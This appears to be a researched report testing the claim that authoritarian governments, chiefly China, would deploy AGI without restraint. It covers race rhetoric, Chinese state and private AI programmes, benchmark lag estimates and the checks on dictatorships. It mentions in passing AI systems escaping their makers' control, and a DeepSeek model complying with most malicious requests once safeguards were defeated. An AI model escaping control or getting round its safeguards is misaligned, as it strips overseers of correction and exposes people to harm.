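# State and military AGI programmes and the risk of unrestrained deployment by authoritarian governments

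## The claim, who makes it, and the terms it uses

Many politicians, company executives and analysts claim that an authoritarian government would use very powerful AI without restraint unless other countries prevent it. They nearly always mean China, the only authoritarian state with developers close to the most advanced work. They use the claim to argue for faster AI development in democracies, limits on selling advanced chips to China, and restrictions on who may use the strongest American models.

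Most versions of the claim concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds capable humans at nearly all cognitive work. Others concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Speakers often blur the two, and official usage has added to the confusion. Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder (2026) point out in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that by November 2026 the White House was calling AI in general "superintelligence".

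A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building one takes a great deal of compute, which is the computing power used to train and run AI models and comes mostly from specialised chips. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Whoever has the weights can run and alter the model, so a government could acquire a powerful system by stealing a file. Deployment means putting a model to use, whether by public release, by sale, or inside a government or army, where outsiders may never see it.

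An authoritarian state is one in which free elections cannot remove the rulers and independent courts cannot bind them. Restraint means holding back from building, releasing or using an AI system because of the harm it could do. That includes harm from a system that malfunctions or escapes control, and harm from a working system that a government uses against its own citizens or other countries. A government could be very careful about malfunctions and still use a reliable system to hunt dissidents.

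### The five premises

Written out in full, the claim has five premises:

1. An authoritarian state is trying to build AGI.
2. It could succeed first, or soon after others.
3. It would deploy the system with less restraint than others would.
4. The harm would be grave and hard to reverse.
5. Outsiders can prevent or delay this at a cost smaller than the harm.

Doubts about the premises compound. Someone who gave each of the first four an 80% chance, assuming in each case that the earlier ones hold, would put the chance of the harm at about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The argument could still hold at that probability, since people insure against much less likely disasters, and even a one-in-fifty chance of permanent dictatorship could justify an expensive response. But the lower probability affects premise 5, because a policy's cost has to be smaller than the harm it would avert, weighted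 by how likely that harm is, and this may be far less than the worst case.

Speakers often put premise 3 in absolute terms, as if an authoritarian state would show no restraint at all. The comparative form above is easier to defend, and the argument for building AGI first depends on it. Beating China would gain much less if American companies and agencies would deploy the same system just as carelessly. Premise 1 has a gap, because a state could steal the weights of someone else's AGI without having tried to build its own.

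### How the claim developed

The idea of an AI race with China came first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim studied in 2026 how technology companies promoted it. They trace it to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Liu described much of their work in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer. Academics were already uneasy by November 2017, when Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). The paper examined the danger that a race, or even talk of one, would encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely.

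Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), put the claim bluntly to a general audience in 2023. "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay on the firm's site, rejects four common fears about AI, including mass unemployment and machines that kill us, then names Chinese dominance as the greatest risk. Andreessen argues that the Chinese leadership sees AI as a means of controlling its population and intends to spread that model abroad through 5G networks, development loans and consumer apps. That July, Fortune (2023) quoted a starker version, in which Beijing gives other rulers the technology for a "perpetual A.I.-enforced authoritarian state". The argument rests on premises 3 and 4 and does not depend on AGI. Andreessen's remedy is for the West to spread AI through its economy as fast as it can.

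AGI became central to the argument a year later, in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a book-length series of essays called "Situational Awareness". Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, touches on all five premises. Aschenbrenner expected China to mount a serious AGI effort once the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) "wakes up to AGI", but did not say that it already had one. He argued that China could then catch up by building power plants and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing algorithms or weights from poorly guarded American laboratories. On premise 3, he wrote that China could move through the most dangerous stage of development more quickly if Beijing were willing to be less cautious. On premise 4, he argued that robotic police and soldiers, obedient to one leader, would end the coups and revolts that have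 brought down past dictatorships. He also argued that a lead of two years, unlike one of two months, would let the United States pause for perhaps six months to make its own systems safe.

Aschenbrenner conceded that he did not know the CCP's intentions and that it might behave responsibly even with superintelligence, but he thought its record made it unwise to count on that. Kannegieter (2024), writing for the legal site Lawfare, objected to the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's forecast that AGI could arrive by 2027.

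In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China, made AGI its first recommendation. All 12 members approved the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority to fund AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating to secure them national priority. The commissioners defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, but added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence. The recommendation's stated goal is American leadership, and it includes nothing about restraint.

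By July 2025, racing was official policy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens by describing a race for "global dominance", and the White House's *AI Action Plan* page explains that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. This argument is about market share and barely relies on premises 3 and 4. Individual officials have supplied those premises, using fear of a rival to argue for less restraint at home. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a critique from May 2026, collects examples. Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose aims do not quite match its users'.

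Democrats and Republicans differ little on this. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has warned that falling behind China in AI would mean falling behind everywhere, and John Moolenaar, Republican chair of the House committee on the CCP, told a hearing that the United States must keep a "decisive lead", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

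The fullest recent statement of the claim is *2028*, a policy paper published on 14 May 2026 by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Anthropic begins by arguing that the political systems that produce the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use, so responsibility should rest with elected governments.

The next risk is repression. Authoritarian rulers have always depended on human enforcers to watch and punish people, which has limited the rulers' reach. AI could remove that limit. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring, and to China's export of such tools to other autocracies.

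China's army already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support hacking. Anthropic expects a government that controls a new capability to deploy it within weeks. Its example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, which can on its own find software vulnerabilities and chain them together. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had reached that level first, the CCP would have been able to use the capability first, against American infrastructure.

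Anthropic then argues that a close race pushes companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly and makes governments reluctant to regulate. It adds that Chinese developers start from a lower standard. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for defeating safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures describe what companies do before a release, so they are weak evidence about how the Chinese state would handle AGI. On that question, Anthropic relies on China's record of surveillance and hacking.

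The rest of the argument is about premises 2 and 5. Anthropic says China has talent, energy and data but lacks compute. It cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet it describes the lead of American models as "at least several months", and attributes the small gap to two workarounds. Chinese companies smuggle in American chips or use them remotely in data centres abroad. They also practise distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger American ones, and they harvest those outputs through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic thinks Washington and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed both routes.

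Two scenarios for 2028 illustrate the choice. In the first, Washington closes the routes, and no Chinese model matches an American laboratory's breakthrough model until 2029 or 2030. Democracies set the norms in the meantime and negotiate with Beijing from a position of strength. In the second, Washington leaves the routes open or loosens its rules. Chinese models trail by only a few months, Beijing deploys them faster across its economy and army, and cheap Chinese systems spread, especially in poorer countries. Anthropic therefore asks for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and support for exports of American AI.

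Anthropic is more careful than Aschenbrenner in one respect. It warns that the word "race" suggests a finish line, and instead describes a continuing contest. But even its good scenario is a delay of a year or two, so the benefit depends on what democracies do with that time, and the paper covers how to gain the time in much more detail than how to use it. It also leaves out some awkward cases, such as a comfortable American lead combined with careless American deployment, or an agreement on limits between two countries that are nearly level. Anthropic does favour safety talks with Chinese experts, though it expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead.

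### Who promotes the idea of a race, and who gains

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim looked at how companies used the race with China to advance their policy aims. Military suppliers are the clearest examples. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. According to Transformer, Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022 and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

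Other companies stand to gain lighter regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on facial recognition would put American firms behind Chinese ones. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign whose message was that SB 1047, a Californian bill on safety testing, would let China take the lead, and Meta funded a group that ran similar advertisements in 2025. When the government asked for suggestions for its Action Plan, OpenAI sent comments that mention China more than 30 times, in support of proposals ranging from data centres to looser copyright rules on training data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned US intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said the company needed billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official came to regard the warning as a sales pitch.

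Other work finds the same pattern. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) shows that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google described AI as a contest between nations in their submissions on the Action Plan. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses first tied unfettered development to American values and that senators then took up the theme. Andreessen himself has said that once China comes up in Washington, people suddenly want American technology companies to succeed (Fortune, 2023).

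Companies have conflicting commercial interests in chip export controls. Anthropic wants tighter controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which would like to sell to those competitors, calls export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. A trade body that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also resisted stronger controls. Investors have a stake too. Shortly after "Situational Awareness" appeared, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

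Hashim, who co-wrote the study, has some connection to this network as the editor of Transformer. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), once gave OpenAI $30 million and also supported two think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China. Liu discloses this connection, and any influence it had would have worked against the study's conclusion.

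The evidence is good for one part of that conclusion, that companies used the race to get things they wanted, though Liu allows that some advocates are sincere. Ó hÉigeartaigh also calls a race towards decisive strategic advantage, a superiority so large that its holder could dominate all rivals, a "dangerous fiction". That claim depends on what China is really doing, so evidence about American lobbying cannot establish it. Even if the race is a fiction now, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

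A speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to ask for better evidence, but it doesn't determine whether the premises are true. Anthropic and Nvidia each say the policy they favour would keep America ahead, and each would profit from that policy, but knowing this doesn't establish whether chip controls slow Chinese developers. The same applies to critics in Beijing. In June 2026 the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, published *From dark money campaigns to official narratives*, which highlighted a Wired investigation into an American group that paid influencers about $5,000 a video to present Chinese AI as a threat. The article treated this as proof that Washington hypes the danger. The payments are evidence of a publicity campaign, but they don't show that the danger is exaggerated.

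## What counts as a state AGI programme, who has one, and how near it is to the frontier

The first two premises are that an authoritarian state is trying to build AGI, and that it could succeed first or soon after others. Whether they hold depends partly on whose efforts count as the state's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, "CCP-associated projects will pull ahead" (quoted in a December 2026 essay by Zilan Qian of GovAI). "CCP-associated projects" could cover anything from a ministry's laboratory to a start-up with offices in Beijing.

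### Four kinds of programme

A state AGI programme is an effort to build AGI that a government funds, directs or can take over. Programmes can be sorted by who pays, who sets the goal and who gets to use the result first. First use matters most to the risk of reckless deployment, because a government can't deploy a system until it has one. A government that spends nothing but can seize a finished model is therefore better placed to deploy AGI than one that funds an unsuccessful laboratory.

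| Kind | Who pays | Who sets the goal | Who gets first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central government project | The state | The state | The state |
| State-backed institute | Mostly the state | Its scientists, within official priorities | The institute and its state partners |
| Private developer that the state can direct | Investors and customers, with some state help | The company, unless the state steps in | The company, unless the state steps in |
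| Army that adopts finished models | The army pays for use, not for development | The developer | Usually the developer and its other customers |

The usual model for a central project is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. An army that adopts finished models isn't trying to build AGI, so the Chinese army's use of DeepSeek's models is evidence about deployment and has no bearing on premise 1.

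In countries where no independent court can object, officials could also turn a private developer into a central project by giving an order, and outsiders might not find out for some time.

### China's state institutes

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is the clearest example of a state-backed institute. The city of Beijing and two national ministries supported its creation in 2020, according to the Jamestown Foundation's October 2025 analysis, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. Its director, Zhu Songchun, is a computer-vision researcher who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. CSET, a centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and security, found that BIGAI had recruited about 30 leading scientists who had trained at American and British universities. In October 2022 BIGAI became the host of China's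 only national key laboratory for general AI.

Zhu told high-level state bodies that the project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programmes that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. This was a scientist's pitch to funders, much like Sam Altman's warning to American intelligence officials in 2017, and not a statement of government policy.

BIGAI has chosen not to build large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Zhu's slogan is "small data, big task", meaning that an agent should learn from few examples by acting in a world, as a child does. BIGAI's main demonstration is Tong Tong, a simulated child that does household chores. Tong Tong started with toys on a tabletop, then moved to an apartment with a simulated family, a kindergarten and a small town. In an interview that appears in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*,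 Zhu calls Tong Tong the first AGI agent, so by his definition AGI already exists. He also complains that most people at companies who talk about AGI use the term to raise funds. BIGAI's funding and stated aim certainly make it a state AGI programme, but it isn't pursuing the kind of AGI that worries US policymakers.

Zhu's ideas are getting a larger trial in Wuhan. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two projects in the same high-tech zone. In 2021, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and the zone announced a project to supply local industry with AI. Its main model, Zidong Taichu, handles several kinds of data and has a claimed 100 billion parameters. Peking University leads the other project, an institute founded in 2022 with Zhu as chief scientist. It is building a "social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people that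 draws on data about real individuals, groups and public services. Zhu has said it will help officials to manage very large cities, give early warning of problems and monitor population movement.

Both projects are based on the theory that an AI will gradually become more general by acting in a real city and learning from what happens, so deployment would be a form of training. Hannas and colleagues treat this as a serious alternative route to AGI and warn that it has had little attention abroad. They rely largely on announcements, city statistics and the scientists' own descriptions, which are better evidence of ambition and state support than of capability.

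Computing capacity is a rough check on how near Zidong Taichu is to the frontier. The Wuhan centre that hosts it had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024, or 4 × 10^17 operations per second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10^25 operations, though it labels the figure speculative. The centre would need more than five years at full capacity to do that much computation. Wuhan expected the whole city to have 75 times the centre's capacity in 2025. That would cut the time to under a month, but the capacity is spread across several centres and many users share it.

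### The companies at China's frontier

China's strongest models come from companies. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) names Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as the developers whose models have challenged American ones.

Chinese AI developers get most of their money from private sources. *Full Stack* (2025), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, found that Alibaba, ByteDance and other technology companies were investing tens of billions of dollars, while the state added an $8.2 billion fund for start-ups, vouchers for subsidised compute and a network to pool computing resources. RAND credits private companies with most of the industry's growth and calls some of the state's help wasteful. Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its 2025 revenue was $105 million, which is tiny for a frontier developer,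 so it depends on investors who are willing to wait for returns.

The companies also set their own goals, some as ambitious as those of any company in California. DeepSeek's declared aim is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. The Jamestown Foundation treats Wu's remark as a sign of what the Party-state now believes, though an executive would also say this to investors.

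It is harder to establish whether the state gets first use of a model. Most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so the government gets a published model at the same time as everyone else. A secret national project would be unlikely to publish its weights. But Beijing could demand a model before its release or forbid the release, and the company could not appeal to an independent court. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are best described as private developers that the state can direct, though it is unclear whether the state will want to.

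### The United States, Russia and the Gulf

No government has publicly announced a central project to build AGI. The US Genesis Mission is the closest by reputation. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order that compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directed the Department of Energy to connect its laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data and use them to train models and agents for research. The government funds the mission, and its laboratories are among the first users. But the goal is to speed up science in fields such as energy and materials, and the department signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because they have the strongest general models.

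The USCC's 2024 proposal for a publicly funded race to AGI comes much closer to a state AGI programme, although the commissioners did not say who would use the result first. If a commission in Beijing had published the same text, American analysts would surely have cited it as proof of premise 1.

Russia's best-known effort is GigaChat, a family of models from Sberbank, a majority state-owned bank. In the Gulf, Abu Dhabi's government funds the institute that makes the Falcon models, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, an AI company that builds data centres and Arabic-language models. These count as state programmes because of their funding, and some of their leaders talk about AGI. None is near the frontier, and the Gulf projects depend on American chips that the US government can withhold.

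### Does Beijing want AGI?

The Jamestown Foundation says that AGI has become an explicit goal of Chinese policy. It first cites the 2017 national AI plan, which lists theory for "general" AI among its research goals. In 2018, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that scientists should explore uncharted areas of AI. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed American investors, he urged the Politburo to seize the initiative in AI. Local governments meanwhile began to use the term AGI. In 2023, Beijing's city government promised to pool compute, create training datasets and explore new paths towards AGI. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan, and Shanghai announced a programme in April 2025.

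In August 2025, the State Council issued its "AI+" policy, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Many analysts read the policy as proof that Beijing cares about applications rather than AGI. The Jamestown Foundation argues that both belong to one strategy, in which applications bring growth and legitimacy, and frontier research brings control of the technology. If that is right, Beijing's interest in applications isn't evidence against an interest in AGI.

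CSET looked at scientific papers instead of official documents. It collected 850 studies from 2018 to 2022 by scientists in China on topics that could lead to AGI, such as brain-inspired computing, and concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI are genuine. The team chose the papers by hand and left out thousands on self-driving cars, drones and similar applications. CSET acknowledges that the collection therefore shows that the research exists, but not how much weight China gives it.

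The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", and CSET has used both translations. So a provincial scheme with that name may only subsidise businesses that use large language models. Anhui's plan, for example, came with a national contest for *applications* of general AI, which attracted more than 300 teams.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, took the opposite view in The Wire China in 2025. They say that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent and regard today's methods as a promising but probably inadequate step towards it. They found no sign of investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target. RAND similarly describes Beijing's discussion of AI as less abstract than Washington's and more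 concerned with industry. The target is a $100 billion AI sector by 2030 and over $1 trillion of added value in other industries, though RAND also includes military capabilities among Beijing's aims. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Beijing's policy focus and constraints on the industry have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress.

Spending is the best evidence against the view that China is racing to build AGI. The $8.2 billion start-up fund is small compared with RAND's figure of $100 billion to $500 billion for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. RAND also found that China allocates its AI chips inefficiently among companies. A government racing to build AGI with too few chips would presumably give them to one or two developers.

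The weakness of the case is that it relies on an absence of evidence. A secret project might not appear in budgets or speeches, and advisers who doubted AGI in 2025 may have changed their minds after seeing the 2026 models. Aschenbrenner always forecast that Beijing would recognise AGI's importance late and then move fast, so an apparent lack of urgency in 2025 doesn't refute him.

Current policy texts mostly fit the economic reading. The AI+ targets are for adoption, with smart devices and AI agents meant to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for carrying out AI+ in full and taking the commanding heights of AI's industrial *applications*. The Korea Times reported that by September 2026 Chinese officials were also warning of AI-driven threats to security and governance. These warnings suggest that officials take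 powerful AI seriously, but do not show that they are trying to build AGI.

Premise 1 seems true in a weak sense. The Chinese state funds research that it calls AGI, and it supports companies that want to build AGI for their own reasons. There is no good public evidence for the stronger version, that China has a national crash programme. But the wider claim may hold without one. If a Chinese company reached AGI, Beijing's power over the company at that moment would matter much more than its intentions in 2025.

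### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model then available, found the most recent date on which no available model was significantly better, and counted the days since. This is a fair proxy for China's position, since Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, but it isn't a direct comparison of China and the United States.

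The four-month estimate depends heavily on the word "significantly". The average gap in that period was 8 points, and Epoch AI has found that the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, which implies a lag of nearly seven months. Part of the difference is probably because Epoch counts a statistical tie as catching up, and ties are common when scores are this uncertain. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145 in September 2025, but its confidence interval ran from 140 to 153. The low end is the level of GPT-5 nano, one of OpenAI's small, cheap models, and the high end is above GPT-5.2, a flagship.

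The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and analyses the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model with an even chance at a task would have about a 76% chance if it were 200 points stronger, and a 91% chance if it were 400 points stronger. CAISI then finds the American model with the nearest score and compares the two models' release dates.

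In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks it matched a model from February, a lag of four months.

CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in its findings, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI has a political agenda. CAISI's chart in May showed the gap widening, whereas the independent Artificial Analysis index showed it holding steady. But CAISI reported a smaller lag two months later, and its numbers are not far from those of the UK's AI Security Institute. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the institute estimated in July that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four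 to seven months behind, down from a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

Other sources say the gap has almost disappeared. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 called it "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October.

A small gap in test scores can hide a long lag, because many tests have become too easy to separate the best models. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 93% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%. CAISI keeps PortBench private so developers can't train on it, which is a good reason to trust it more.

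Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, produced the year's biggest swing in opinion. It ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the American lead might have collapsed. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, cut an estimate of that lead from six to nine months to three to five. But the model's results were uneven. The Decoder reported that users voted it the best at designing web pages, but that it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, while some American models solved close to 90%. The British and American governments' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found it well below the frontier in cyber tasks. By September newer American models had pushed it down to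 ninth place.

The most recent estimates of China's lag look similar to the old average. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from November 2026, puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind American ones. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published the same month, Ahmed (2026) cited an Epoch estimate of six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and warned that the lag could reach nine. Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

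Chinese models are roughly six or seven months behind the frontier, with a range of about four to nine depending on the test and the month. For premise 2, this means that on present trends a Chinese developer is unlikely to reach AGI first, but quite likely to follow within a year. 80,000 Hours expects China to match Claude Mythos within months.

That conclusion is tentative for two reasons. All these methods measure how long ago American models had the same score, but China could need more or less time than that to catch up. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a six-month lag could come to mean a far larger difference in ability. The tests also cover only models that developers have released or shared with testers, so they miss any that a company or government keeps private.

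### Talent, electricity and data

Some analysts expect China to close the gap because it has more of the resources needed to develop AI. Qian reviews three of these supposed advantages and finds that none would matter much during a limited slowdown by American companies. But a resource that makes no difference within a year could still matter over ten years.

People who argue from talent cite China's huge number of science graduates and the researchers who have returned from the United States, such as Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. Qian replies that these returnees are exceptions. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries and have less compute for experiments. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

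The 87% figure describes people who had already emigrated by 2019, and 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of China's top graduates now stay to work there. And if DeepSeek can stay within eight months of the frontier with a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, headcount may not be much of an obstacle.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply, and power is of little use for AI without advanced chips and memory, which are China's main shortage. Qian's objection that China generates less electricity per person seems irrelevant, since a data centre's power needs don't depend on how many people live nearby. Cheap power does help China run less efficient chips. It would matter much more if the chip shortage ended, and Aschenbrenner's point about how fast China can build power plants would then be worth reconsidering.

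China's surveillance of its 1.4 billion people probably gives its AI developers little advantage in training data. In pre-training, a model learns from a vast body of text. Laboratories in China and the United States take most of this text from the same public internet, where only about 1.1% of the content is in Chinese. Large Chinese platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers, and Chinese companies have little reason to share data with one another. In post-training, developers improve the model's skills with specialised tasks and feedback, and raw surveillance records are of little help with that.

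Progress also increasingly comes from post-training. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% in late 2026, while pre-training's share fell from 67% to 7%. China's industry for specialised training data is at a much earlier stage than America's.

Qian's reasoning about data assumes that AGI will come from large language models trained roughly as they are now. Zhu Songchun and the Wuhan projects are betting that it won't, and that records of what happens in a real city will prove more valuable than text. If they are right, China's access to such data would be an advantage, and the benchmarks that put it six months behind would be measuring the wrong thing. So far the results all favour language models, including those that Chinese companies build.

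## What restraint means and what could enforce it in a dictatorship

If Chinese developers are likely to reach AGI within a year of American ones, a lot depends on what Beijing would do with it. Premise 3 is that an authoritarian government would show less restraint than others. People who say this may mean that the government would be reckless, repressive or aggressive, and they often don't distinguish between the three.

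### Recklessness, repression and aggression

Recklessness means releasing or running a system that its makers cannot reliably control. Repression means using a working system against the government's own people, and aggression means using one against other states.

A government can be repressive, reckless or aggressive without being the other two. A careful police state is repressive without being reckless, and a democracy can respect its citizens' rights and still attack its neighbours.

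These charges partly conflict, because repression and aggression require a system that obeys, while recklessness is dangerous because the system might not obey. A dictator who wants AI to hunt dissidents therefore has a selfish reason to want it to be reliable. He could still be both repressive and reckless if he wrongly believes he controls the system.

Each charge also needs its own evidence. Anthropic's example of surveillance in Xinjiang is strong evidence of repression, but it provides little evidence of how carefully Beijing would handle a model that might escape control. Confusing the charges also leads to odd policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes a common argument that democracies must reach AGI first because authoritarian states would use it for surveillance and suppression. Rushing to AGI out of fear of repression makes recklessness more likely.

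*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists loss of control, misuse, war and authoritarian lock-in as separate risks, and treats loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. If that is right, even a fairly careful democracy would probably lose control, so regime type matters much less to the charge of recklessness.

A government can also be reckless before it deploys anything. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should restrain even weaker systems if those systems can speed up AI development, since they may produce catastrophically dangerous successors. It concludes that successful regulation would most likely have to prevent the training of dangerous systems.

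### What can hold a government back

| Source of restraint | How it works | In a dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Voters remove leaders who misuse AI | Absent or rigged |
| Courts | Judges halt a programme or protect its victims | They bind citizens and companies, but not rulers |
| A free press | Reporters expose accidents and abuses | Mostly absent, though foreign reporters and defectors fill part of the gap |
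| Officials or companies that refuse | Staff resign, leak, delay or disobey | Weaker, because refusal can mean prison |
| Fear of retaliation | A rival can strike back | Roughly as strong as elsewhere |
| Rulers' fear of losing power | Leaders avoid whatever could bring them down | Often stronger |

China lacks most of the restraints that come from outside the government. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* describes strict controls on the media, universities and online speech, and an official ban on any challenge to the Party's monopoly on power. Private life has become much freer as the economy has grown, but the authorities have never tolerated independent organising.

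Refusal is rarer in dictatorships, but it can be decisive. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. This restraint depends on rulers needing people to carry out their orders, and advanced AI might reduce that need.

Fear of retaliation mainly discourages aggression. It does almost nothing for a government's own citizens, who can't strike back.

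Fear of losing power may restrain a dictatorship more than a democracy. An elected leader who loses office usually returns to private life, whereas a fallen dictator may face prison, exile or death. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression reduces the immediate threat to the ruler but makes losing power later more dangerous. The ruler then values loyalty over competence when choosing subordinates, and bad decisions become more likely.

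Fear of losing power gives a ruler a reason to avoid an AI that might escape control, but also a reason to use an obedient one against opponents. It could discourage or encourage aggression, since a lost war can destroy a regime and a victory can strengthen it.

### Why one-party rule might make for caution

Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued in a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that China's leaders have reason to be cautious about AI. Shih thinks Communist Party leaders are very afraid of a foreign enemy or a rival within the Party using AI to take the Party's power, so they want a way to stop everything if necessary. His main evidence is a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier responsible for science and cybersecurity. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said China should invest in AI but could not go all out without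 knowing what the brakes were.

Shih expects the Party to make low-ranking people in every agency and company that uses AI responsible for slowing or stopping it when necessary. He is "all but certain" that a person or team at DeepSeek's headquarters can already shut its AI down, because every major Chinese internet company has such a team.

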